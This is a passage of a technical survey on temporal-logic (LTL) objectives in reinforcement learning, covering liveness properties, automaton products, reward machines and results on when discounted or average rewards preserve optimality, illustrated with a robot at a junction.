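# Temporal-logic liveness guarantees in reinforcement learning: what holds for exact tables and what holds for neural networks

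## Liveness properties, learned policies and the kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system should behave over unlimited time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a tool for checking computer programs. Since the mid-2010s researchers have combined the two. A person writes the task as a temporal formula, software turns the formula into a reward, and a standard learning algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much of that reward as possible.

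Writing a good reward by hand is hard. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people find it more natural to write "always avoid obstacles and reach targets in this specified order" than to attach a number to every possible transition. Outsiders can also test the finished agent against a temporal-logic formula, and several methods for learning from such formulas come with theorems. But most of these theorems are about finite problems in which the learner can store a separate number for every situation, and agents for larger problems mostly use neural networks. Liveness properties require something good to happen eventually or to keep happening for ever. They are difficult for both kinds of learner because watching an agent for a finite time cannot show that it has violated one.

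### Four operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is an infinite sequence of moments together with a list of the basic facts ("atomic propositions") that hold at each moment. Ordinary connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" combine the facts within a moment. Four further operators deal with time:

- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step. A smoke alarm should have power at all times, so G powered.
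- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step. A posted letter should arrive, so F delivered.
- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step. If a traffic light is amber and should turn red one step later, X red holds now.
- ψ U φ ("until"): φ holds at some point, and ψ holds at every step before that. A passenger stays belted until the plane has parked, so belted U parked.

The last is slightly stricter than the everyday word, because the plane must eventually park. F is looser than most people would like. It sets no deadline, so a letter satisfies F delivered however late it arrives.

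X and U are enough to define F and G. For a run $w$, let $w[j{:}]$ be what remains after dropping the first $j$ steps. The run $w$ satisfies X φ when $w[1{:}]$ satisfies φ. It satisfies ψ U φ when, for some $j \ge 0$, $w[j{:}]$ satisfies φ and $w[k{:}]$ satisfies ψ for every $k < j$. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ for "not F not φ".

The operators can be nested. GF φ means that at every step, φ holds then or at some later step, so φ holds infinitely often. FG φ means that from some step onwards φ always holds. A lamp that blinks forever satisfies GF on but not FG on. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates three classic control exercises into these operators. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered car out of a valley is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG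 up. Longer tasks are conjunctions of such formulas. The office robot in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), has to visit each of two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the informal distinction between safety and liveness in 1977. A safety property means that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property means that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the definition of liveness precise by treating a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a run in the set, so every violation occurs at an identifiable step. It is a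 liveness property if every finite sequence can be extended to an infinite run in the set.

G powered is a safety property, because the first moment without power violates it permanently. F delivered is a liveness property, and so is GF station for a robot that should keep returning to a station. The "good thing" in GF station is an infinite collection of visits rather than a single event, which the definition allows. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the letter arrives within ten days" has failed if the letter has not arrived by the eleventh day.

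Many useful properties are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. The seat-belt formula combines a safety property (the belt does not come off before the plane parks) with a liveness property (the plane parks). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and that only the trivial property, which every run satisfies, is both. To prove a safety property, one shows that each step preserves some invariant, while to prove a liveness property, one needs a quantity that measures the distance to the good event and cannot keep falling forever without the event occurring.

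The definition ranges over all conceivable sequences, including those that the environment cannot produce. A robot lying at the bottom of a shaft has not logically violated GF station, since one can write down a continuation in which it visits the station daily. But if it is physically unable to leave the shaft, it can no longer satisfy the property. So in a particular environment, a single step can make a liveness property impossible to satisfy, even though no finite record violates the formula.

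### "Eventually", "infinitely often" and "eventually always"

Liveness includes requirements of different strengths. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) classify them more finely, by how many of a run's prefixes belong to a given set of good finite histories.

| Class | Opening stretches that must be good | Typical formula | Can a finite record confirm the formula? | Can it refute the formula? |
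|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | G a | no | yes |
| Guarantee | at least one | F a | yes | no |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | GF a | no | no |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | FG a | no | no |

Recurrence and persistence each strictly contain both safety and guarantee. The negation of a recurrence property is a persistence property, and vice versa. For example, a run fails GF a exactly when it satisfies FG not-a. Two compound classes, obligation and reactivity, cover the Boolean combinations. The recurrence class is closed under "and", so the office-robot formula is a recurrence property, although only its first part looks like one. F a, GF a and FG a belong to different classes in this hierarchy, but all three are liveness properties in the older division into safety and liveness.

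Finitary formulas are below all of these. Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if whether a run satisfies it depends only on the run's first $H$ steps, for some fixed $H$. An example is "a holds now and at the next step". (Manna and Pnueli use "finitary" differently, for any set of finite sequences.) The finitary formulas are exactly those in both the safety and the guarantee class, and Spot, a software library for temporal logic, reports them as the bottom class of the hierarchy.

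Every finitary formula expresses a safety property, and only the trivial property is both a safety and a liveness property, so no nontrivial liveness property is decidable within a finite horizon. This matters for learning because Yang and colleagues found that a general sample guarantee is possible only for finitary formulas.

### Agents, policies and values

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. This distribution does not depend on how the agent reached the current state. A labelling function lists the atomic propositions true in each state, so each run of the MDP gives a sequence of labels that either satisfies or violates an LTL formula.

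A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state, while more general ones may use the whole history and may randomise. Once the policy is fixed, every formula has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that an infinite run satisfies it. Learning from LTL aims to maximise this probability by sampling, without knowing the transition probabilities. The best policy may need memory. For example, a policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomise will always turn the same way at a crossroads between two offices, so it will never serve both. The standard remedy is to run a small automaton alongside the MDP and let the policy use the automaton's state too.

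Learning algorithms mostly do not maximise satisfaction probability directly. They maximise discounted reward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the value of a state $s$ under a policy π is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows π afterwards. Anyone who knows the action values of the best policy can read that policy off by picking, in each state, the action with the highest one.

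Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. The agent keeps a current guess $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it moves the guess a fraction α of the way towards a fresh estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

In tabular learning, each estimate has its own cell in a table, and an update changes only that cell. An "exact table" can represent the true values without error, although its estimates are still noisy during learning. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for a table. It needs function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, computes the value or the action from a description of the state. States share these parameters, so an update after one experience also changes the estimates for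 states the agent did not visit. This lets the agent generalise, but it also removes a premise on which the proofs for tables rely.

### A robot at a junction

A robot that must visit a station infinitely often (GF station) illustrates the differences. The station lies on a patrol loop. Once on the loop, the robot makes no further decisions and keeps circling, passing the station on every lap. It starts at a junction off the loop, where it has two options.

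The shortcut takes one step. It puts the robot on the loop with probability 0.9 and leaves it stuck for ever with probability 0.1. The corridor has 20 cells, and in each one the robot can advance or wait. The corridor leads to the loop for certain, in 21 steps if the robot never waits.

The shortcut satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and the corridor satisfies it with probability 1 as long as the robot keeps moving. The formula doesn't depend on speed, so a robot that waits a thousand times in each cell before advancing still satisfies GF station with probability 1. A robot that waits forever in just one cell satisfies it with probability 0, but an observer who sees a robot waiting cannot tell which of the two it is.

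### Five guarantees

When a paper offers "guarantees" for learning from temporal logic, it may mean any of several things. Alur and colleagues, surveying the field in 2021, found methods that covered only runs of known length, methods whose convergence proofs assumed that the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, and methods that were correct for some setting of a parameter which nobody could compute without knowing the transition probabilities. Five claims need separating:

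1. Optimality preservation: every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula.
2. Convergence: as training continues without end, the learned policy approaches the best one.
3. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"): after a number of samples that one can state in advance, the policy is with high probability close to the best.
4. Robustness: a policy that is close to best for the reward is also close to best for the formula.
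5. Certification: this particular policy, the one that training actually produced, satisfies the formula, either with probability 1 or with some stated probability.

Optimality preservation can fail at the junction. Suppose arriving on the loop is worth 1 in future reward and γ is 0.99. The shortcut is then worth 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 and the corridor 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.81, so the best policy for the reward takes the shortcut and gets stuck one time in ten. A γ closer to 1 would fix this case, but the designer has to choose γ before knowing the probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises when the formula is to reach a goal. For any discounted reward fixed in advance, even one that depends on the whole history, some transition probabilities make a best policy for the reward suboptimal for the formula. In their counterexample, one action reaches the goal quickly but might fail,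 and the other is certain to reach it after a long random wait.

Convergence is a property of the learning algorithm. Tabular Q-learning converges for discounted reward if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks α at a suitable rate. Convergence alone does not help if the reward is wrong. At the junction with γ = 0.99, a convergent learner reliably settles on the shortcut. Convergence also does not guarantee that learning will finish by any particular time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) prove a strong form of convergence for reaching a goal in a finite MDP. With probability 1, there is a stage of training after which every policy their algorithm outputs is exactly optimal. That stage depends on features of the MDP that the learner does not know, such as how much better the best policies are than the rest. The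 result is itself an "eventually always" statement about the learner, and no finite amount of training can confirm that the stage has been reached.

Unlike a guarantee of convergence in the limit, a PAC guarantee, as Alur and colleagues define it, bounds the number of policies the learner ever outputs that are not near-optimal. The bound is computed from the number of states and actions, the size of the specification, the tolerance and the permitted chance of failure, and may not depend on the transition probabilities. Efficient algorithms with such bounds exist for discounted reward. Transferring a bound from the reward to the formula requires robustness as well as optimality preservation, because after finitely many samples the learner has only a near-optimal policy, and optimality preservation applies only to optimal ones.

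A policy with nearly optimal discounted reward can be very unlikely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a lap of the patrol loop takes ten steps and earns one unit of reward, and a policy cuts a corner, with a one-in-a-million chance per lap of falling down a stairwell for good. With γ = 0.99, the risk lowers the policy's discounted reward by about one part in a hundred thousand. But its satisfaction probability is 0, because over infinitely many laps the fall is certain. Alur and colleagues proved that even for safety formulas, no reduction to discounted reward that simulates the environment step by step is robust in general, so the problem is not just a badly chosen reward.

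Certification, unlike the other four guarantees, concerns a single finished policy. It can hold when all the others have failed, since a policy from a botched training run may happen to take the corridor and keep moving. If the junction had no corridor, certification could fail even with the other four in place, because the best possible policy would still get stuck one time in ten. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) describes certification as the gap in current practice, because existing methods might guarantee that the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability but typically offer no guarantee for the policy that training delivers, except possibly when states and actions are finite in number. Certification is arguably the only one of the five that matters directly to somebody about to switch the robot on, and the rest are reasons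 to expect it.

Two of the five guarantees, optimality preservation and robustness, relate a reward to a formula, and neither definition depends on how the learner stores its values. But their importance varies with the learner. A table that keeps improving can in principle reduce its errors to zero, so optimality preservation may be all it needs. A network usually stops with some error left, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly optimal policy is good enough.

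## Automaton products, exhaustive checking and reward machines

An LTL formula describes a whole infinite run, but a learning agent chooses one action at a time. Most methods therefore compile the formula into a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment and tracks progress on the formula. Researchers in program verification were already doing this in the 1980s for systems with known transition probabilities. Reward machines, a newer idea from reinforcement learning, closely resemble these automata but output numerical rewards instead of a verdict on whether the run satisfies the formula. How well those rewards can replace that verdict depends on how the learner adds them up.

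### An automaton for GF station

An automaton for infinite runs has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function δ and an acceptance condition. The transition function gives the next state from the current state and the labels that hold at that step. The acceptance condition determines which infinite runs are accepted. A Büchi automaton has the simplest condition, accepting a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often.

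GF station needs only two states:

| Current state | Next state if the robot is at the station | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (initial) | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ (accepting) | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |

The automaton is in $q_1$ exactly when the robot is at the station, so it visits $q_1$ infinitely often exactly when the robot visits the station infinitely often.

### The product with the environment

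The product MDP has pairs $(s,q)$ as its states, where $s$ is a state of the environment and $q$ a state of the automaton. Its actions are those of the environment. If $P$ gives the environment's transition probabilities and $L(s')$ is the set of labels true in $s'$, then

$$P^{\times}\Big((s,q),\,a,\,\big(s',\,\delta(q,L(s'))\big)\Big) = P(s,a,s'),$$

and every other transition between pairs has probability 0.

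Running the product does not require knowing $P$. After each real step, a program reads the labels, updates $q$ and passes the pair $(s, q)$ to the learner.

Suppose the patrol loop of the robot at the junction has ten cells, one of which is the station. The loop cells, the junction, the 20 corridor cells and the state in which the robot is stuck make 32 environment states, and pairing each with the two automaton states gives 64 pairs. Only 32 of the pairs can occur, because the automaton is in $q_1$ exactly when the robot is in the station cell. In this example, the product is therefore just the original environment with the station marked as accepting.

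The automaton plays a larger role for the robot at the crossroads, which has to visit offices A and B infinitely often (GF A ∧ GF B), because it tracks which office to visit next. Its states are "A next" and "B next". It moves from "A next" to "B next" when the robot reaches A, and back when the robot reaches B. A run is accepting if it moves from "B next" to "A next" infinitely often. (Many papers mark transitions as accepting instead of states, which makes no important difference.) The crossroads appears in the product twice, once with each automaton state, so a policy can turn left at (crossroads, A next) and right at (crossroads, B next).

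This policy is memoryless on the product because it depends only on the current pair, but it needs one bit of memory in the environment. In general, a memoryless policy on the product becomes an environment policy that stores the automaton state, updates it after every step and looks up its action from the current pair. When the automaton is deterministic, each environment run corresponds to exactly one product run, so the two policies have the same satisfaction probability.

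### Acceptance conditions

Deterministic Büchi automata can express every recurrence property, but not all of LTL. For example, none of them recognises FG up, the formula for swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. Richer conditions cover all the ω-regular properties, which are those that some finite automaton on infinite runs can recognise. They include everything in LTL and some properties outside it, such as "the lamp is on at every even-numbered step". Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*, set out the main options, colouring the relevant sets of states red and green:

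- Büchi: the run visits a given set of accepting states infinitely often.
- Rabin: there is a list of pairs, each with a red set and a green set. For at least one pair, the run visits the red set only finitely often and the green set infinitely often.
- Streett: there is again a list of pairs, but for every pair the run must visit the red set only finitely often or the green set infinitely often. This suits fairness requirements such as "if requests keep arriving, grants keep arriving".

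A deterministic Rabin automaton for FG up needs one state for "up" (green) and one for "down" (red).

On a product with a Rabin condition, some memoryless policy is always optimal, so the agent needs no memory beyond the automaton state. A Streett condition can require more. For example, GF A ∧ GF B is a Streett condition with two pairs, in which every state is red and the green sets are the visits to A and to B. The automaton only has to register the current label, so the product state at the crossroads is the same whichever office the robot has just left, and a memoryless policy always turns the same way. This need for extra memory is awkward for Q-learning, which learns one value per state and action. Translating a deterministic Streett automaton into a Büchi automaton adds the missing memory, but Hahn and colleagues note that the number of states can grow exponentially.

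Reinforcement learning mostly uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs), which keep the simple Büchi condition and still cover all ω-regular properties. An LDBA has an initial part, which may offer a choice of next state, and a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting states and which the automaton cannot leave. An LDBA for FG up waits in an initial state and can jump at any moment to an accepting state, where it stays as long as the pendulum is up. If the pendulum drops after the jump, the automaton enters a dead state permanently. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent, which amounts to declaring that the pendulum will stay up from now on.

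### Choices that depend on the future

Some nondeterministic automata cannot form a useful product with an MDP. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance, but the right choices may depend on future labels, which an agent in an MDP cannot see when it has to choose.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, but must guess each letter before it appears and cannot recover from a wrong guess. If a fair coin produces the letters, the true satisfaction probability is 1. But an agent making the automaton's choices in the product guesses the first $n$ letters correctly with probability $2^{-n}$, so its probability of acceptance is 0, and a learner would conclude that a trivially true formula was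 impossible to satisfy.

The best acceptance probability in the product is at most the best satisfaction probability in the environment. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if the two are equal for every finite MDP. All deterministic automata are good for MDPs, and so are the LDBAs that the usual translations from LTL produce. Roughly, these LDBAs work because a run in a finite MDP eventually settles into a region where chance no longer affects its long-run behaviour, and the agent can wait until then to jump.

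An automaton can be good for MDPs and still be hard to learn with. The usual LDBA constructions may offer exponentially many jumps in the size of the original automaton, and a wrong jump cannot be undone. A program with access to the whole model can find the right jump by working backwards from success, but a learner must find it by trial and error. Hahn and colleagues therefore constructed "slim" automata, with at most two successors per state and letter. Their experiments suggest that learning benefits when an automaton leaves less room for wrong choices or allows the agent to correct them.

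### What an exhaustive check computes

If the transition probabilities are known, a probabilistic model checker can compute the highest achievable satisfaction probability and a policy that achieves it, without any learning.

The computation relies on end components, which are sets of product states with one or more permitted actions in each state. These actions never lead outside the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in it to any other. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recall two classical facts about end components. First, an agent can stay inside one forever and, with probability 1, visit every state in it infinitely often. Second, under any policy, the run ends up in some end component with probability 1. So for a Büchi condition, the best the agent can do is maximise its chance of reaching an end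 component that contains an accepting state.

The junction has 22 end components. One is the patrol loop, which is the only one that contains an accepting state. Another is the stuck state. The other 20 are single corridor cells with "wait" as the permitted action, because a robot can stay in any of them forever.

For a Büchi condition, the check goes as follows:

1. Build the part of the product that the agent can reach.
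2. Split its graph into strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. Delete every action that might leave its component and every state left without actions, and split again. When nothing more changes, the remaining pieces are the maximal end components.
3. Keep the pieces that contain an accepting state.
4. Compute the maximum probability of reaching one of them.

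Step 4 solves the equations

$$x(v) = \max_a \sum_{v'} P^{\times}(v,a,v')\, x(v')$$

with $x(v) = 1$ for states in the accepting pieces. At the junction, the stuck state has value 0 and every corridor cell has value 1. The shortcut is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the robot should take the corridor, and the maximum satisfaction probability is 1.

End components complicate this step in two ways. First, the equation for the stuck state is $x = x$, which any number solves, so the checker has to take the smallest solution. An algorithm that starts from an upper bound of 1 and tries to lower it will stay at 1 there. Palasamudram and colleagues avoid this in their learning algorithm by merging each maximal end component into a single state. Second, a policy that always picks an action with the highest value can still fail. In a corridor cell, waiting and advancing both have value 1, since a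 robot that waits now can still advance later. If a program chooses arbitrarily between them, the robot may wait forever and satisfy the formula with probability 0. The checker must choose highest-value actions that also make progress towards the target.

With these precautions, the check takes time polynomial in the size of the product. It covers every run of the model, including runs that no test would produce. But it requires the probabilities and a finite product small enough to enumerate.

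### Why the probabilities often do not matter

Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the set of states from which an agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. Graph algorithms can find this set in less than quadratic time. The transition probabilities matter only for calculating the chance of reaching the set from other states.

To see why, suppose a policy keeps the robot inside a region from which it can always still reach the target within $n$ steps. Let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability under that policy. In any block of $n$ steps, the robot hits the target with probability at least $p^n$. It misses in $k$ successive blocks with probability at most

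$$(1 - p^n)^k,$$

which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. Lowering $p$ makes the wait longer but leaves the limit unchanged. If the corridor had a door that opened on only one attempt in a thousand, the robot would still get through with probability 1. Similarly, reducing the shortcut's risk from one in ten to one in a million does not make it a way of satisfying the formula with probability 1. That would require a risk of exactly 0, and then the transition to the stuck state would no longer exist.

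This argument works only if the MDP is finite. For example, suppose a counter goes up by one with probability $u$ and down by one otherwise. It returns to zero with probability 1 if $u$ is at most one half, but not if $u$ is larger, although the possible transitions are the same in both cases. The argument fails because the counter can get arbitrarily far from zero, so no single $n$ works for every state.

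Even the graph is hard for a learner to establish. The learner can confirm that a transition is possible by observing it, but can never rule out a transition just because it has not happened yet.

### Reward machines

A reward machine also moves between a finite number of states as events occur, but it issues a reward at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a tuple $(U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r)$. Here $U$ is the finite set of ordinary states, $u_0$ is the initial state, and $F$ is the set of terminal states, where the machine stops. The function $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state from the current one and the labels that hold, and $\delta_r$ assigns each machine state a reward function over environment transitions. In a "simple" reward machine, $\delta_r$ gives a number directly from the machine state and the labels.

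Their running example is an office robot that should fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_0$ | reaches the coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (carrying coffee) | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
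| $u_1$ | reaches the office | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

Entering the office gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, so no reward function over the robot's position alone could express the task. But the reward is an ordinary function of position and machine state together, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. A reward machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how often the robot has visited a room.

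These machines can be generated from formulas instead of written by hand. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) starts from a list of formulas, each with a reward attached. The method translates every formula into a finite automaton that accepts or rejects finite histories, runs the automata in parallel, and gives a formula's reward whenever the history so far satisfies it. The number of machine states is at most the product of the automata's sizes. Each automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, although existing tools often produce much smaller ones.

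### How reward machines differ from automaton products

Reward machines and automaton products both pair the environment's state with the state of a finite-state machine, which serves as memory. A memoryless policy on these pairs is therefore a finite-memory policy in the environment.

They differ in which properties they were designed for. The translation by Camacho and colleagues covers logics over finite traces, along with the "safe" and "co-safe" fragments of LTL, which express safety and guarantee properties. GF station is in neither fragment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) concludes that reward machines are equivalent to regular expressions, cannot express specifications over infinite sequences, and are therefore weaker than LTL. This fairly describes what a reward machine can distinguish at any given moment, but a machine without terminal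 states can run forever. Adding a reward of 1 for entering $q_1$ turns the automaton for GF station into such a machine. This machine has no acceptance condition, so its relation to the formula depends on how the learner combines infinitely many rewards into one number. Under one way of combining them, reward machines capture every ω-regular property.

In both approaches the learner normally sees the current pair and a numerical reward. With an LDBA it also has the jumps as extra actions. Work on reward machines also gives the learner the machine itself. In the QRM algorithm (Q-learning for reward machines), the agent keeps a separate set of action values for each machine state. After every step, it works out what reward and next machine state would have followed from each machine state, and updates all the sets. For example, when the agent walks past the office without coffee, it also learns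 what would have happened if it had been carrying some. With exact tables, QRM still converges to an optimal policy for the reward.

Camacho and colleagues tested this on two grid worlds with tables and on one continuous world with neural networks, running each method 30 times per world. QRM learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning on the pairs. They also added extra rewards, computed from the machine, that steer the agent towards completing the task without changing which policies are optimal. These rewards sped up learning further in both grid worlds but not in the continuous world, and the researchers could not explain why.

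The same tricks would work for any deterministic automaton product, since its transition function is also available. In practice, the two approaches are no longer clearly distinct. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes reward machines as an intermediate form that software generates from logical specifications, and generalises reward machines to probabilistic ones.

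### No discounted reward machine works for reachability

Alur and colleagues showed that no discounted reward fixed in advance preserves optimality for F goal. Their result also applies to rewards with memory.

Their counterexample has four states: a start, the goal, a waiting room and a dead end. The "quick" action leads from the start to the goal with probability $p_1$ and to the dead end otherwise. The "patient" action leads to the waiting room, where the agent stays put at each step with probability $p_3$ and otherwise moves to the goal. Suppose somebody has fixed a reward machine, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ. The proof then finds probabilities that defeat it:

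1. Set $p_1 = p_3 = 1$. The quick action now always reaches the goal, and the patient one never does. To rank them correctly, the machine must give the quick run a higher discounted reward than the run that waits forever, by some margin $\varepsilon > 0$.
2. Choose a time $t$ so large that all rewards after it add up to at most $\varepsilon/2$. Discounting guarantees that such a time exists.
3. Lower $p_3$ very slightly, so that the agent almost certainly remains in the waiting room for the first $t$ steps. The patient action now reaches the goal with probability 1, but its reward is still at least about $\varepsilon/2$ below that of the quick run.
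4. Lower $p_1$ slightly as well. The quick action still earns more, but it reaches the goal with probability below 1, so the policy that is best for the reward is not best for the formula.

The proof does not require the machine to be finite, so the result also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. A fixed number of steps determines the discounted reward to within a small tolerance, but no fixed number is always enough to determine whether the agent will eventually reach the goal.

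*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which the agent earns 1 for each step at the goal. The quick action succeeds half the time, while the patient action leads to a waiting room that releases the agent with probability $e$ per step. It follows from the tutorial's formulas for the two discounted rewards that the patient action has the higher one only if $e > (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. With γ = 0.99, the quick action therefore maximizes the discounted reward if the average wait exceeds 99 steps.

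### Average reward and the limits of a universal machine

Averaging removes the penalty for delay. The limit-average reward of a policy π is

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \liminf_{t\to\infty}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\right],$$

which no finite stretch of the run can affect. Alur and colleagues show that for F goal a two-state machine is enough. It pays 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards, so the expected average equals the probability of ever reaching the goal. Swapping 0 and 1 gives a machine for safety properties.

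GF b is harder. The obvious reward machine gives a reward of 1 whenever b occurs, so it favors policies that produce b more frequently, but the formula only requires b to occur infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that is equally likely to produce one at every step or none at all. The policies' average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher even though it satisfies the formula with probability only 0.5.

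Alur and colleagues proved that no cleverer machine can fix this if it has to work in every environment. Their theorem is about "abstract" reward machines, which see only the labels and not the environment's states or actions. Given any such machine, they construct an environment that defeats it:

1. Feed the machine b at every step and it eventually goes round in a cycle, and the same happens if b never occurs. Every "always b" cycle must have a higher average reward than every "never b" cycle, since otherwise a simple choice between the two would defeat the machine. There are finitely many such cycles, so the gap is at least some $\varepsilon > 0$.
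2. Take a set of machine states that the machine cannot leave once inside. It contains a "never b" cycle, and from some state on that cycle there is a detour that reads b once and comes back.
3. Let the labels drive the machine $m$ times round the "never b" cycle, then once along the detour, and repeat this forever. Now b occurs infinitely often, but if $m$ is large enough, the average reward is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the "never b" average.
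4. Offer the agent this sequence for certain, or a gamble that produces b at every step with probability $p$ and never otherwise. For $p$ close enough to 1, the gamble has the higher average reward, but it satisfies the formula with probability $p$ instead of 1.

The theorem does not settle whether someone who knows a particular environment's states, actions and labels, but not its probabilities, could build a machine for it. Alur and colleagues listed this as an open problem.

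### A machine for each environment

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that every ω-regular objective has a finite reward machine for which any policy that maximizes the average reward is also optimal for the objective.

They first showed that the machine needs memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit it idles forever, so its average reward equals the reward for idling. A car that idles from the start gets the same average. An ordinary reward function therefore cannot distinguish success from failure, even if its designer knows all the probabilities.

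If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, the designer can find the accepting end components of the product in advance. A reward of 1 for every step inside one works for the robot at the junction. The corridor has average reward 1 however long the robot takes on the way, the shortcut has 0.9, and waiting forever has 0. This reward would fail if the robot could also stop in one of the loop's cells. The loop would still be an accepting end component, so a robot that stayed in that cell forever would receive the full reward without ever returning to the station.

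Le and colleagues solve this with accepting end components that permit exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows those actions has no room to loiter, so it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. The machine tracks the automaton state and pays 1 per step while the agent is in such a component and follows the permitted actions. If the agent deviates, the machine pays 0 forever. For this machine, every policy π satisfies

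$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \le \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{formula}),$$

and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability. Any policy within ε of the best average is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability, so the translation is robust as well as optimality-preserving. Alur and colleagues had ruled out that combination for discounted reward.

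When the possible transitions are unknown too, the machine keeps a list of all the product transitions that have occurred and bases rewards on the end components of this partial graph. A flag records whether the agent has deviated from the permitted actions, and a newly discovered transition resets it. The rewards can be wrong for a long time. For example, the corner-cutting robot has a one-in-a-million risk per lap of falling down the stairwell. After a few laps, the recorded graph shows a closed accepting loop, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step. When the robot falls, the machine records the new transition and stops giving rewards. The robot falls with probability 1, so the long-run average reward and the satisfaction probability are both 0. The construction works for any probabilities because the machine needs only the list of possible transitions to identify the right components,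 and any transition that the agent keeps risking will eventually occur.

This does not contradict the theorem about GF b, whose proof fixes the machine first and then constructs an environment in which b is too rare for that machine. Le and colleagues construct the machine after the states and actions are fixed, and its inputs include actual transitions as well as labels. It can therefore detect that the robot is on a loop containing the station and give the same average reward whether a lap takes ten steps or ten thousand. Because the rewards are averaged, this also does not contradict the impossibility result for discounted reward.

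The translation's generality can make the reward machine very large. If the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine is about as large as the automaton. Otherwise, its states include every possible list of observed transitions. With 64 product states and two actions, the robot at the junction has 64 × 2 × 64 = 8,192 conceivable product transitions, so there are up to $2^{8192}$ lists. A program can easily store the current list, but a learner with a table needs separate values for every list it encounters. Le and colleagues also proved that learning converges in the limit under this translation, but they did not implement it, as Palasamudram and colleagues point out.

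## Reward schemes for visiting accepting states forever

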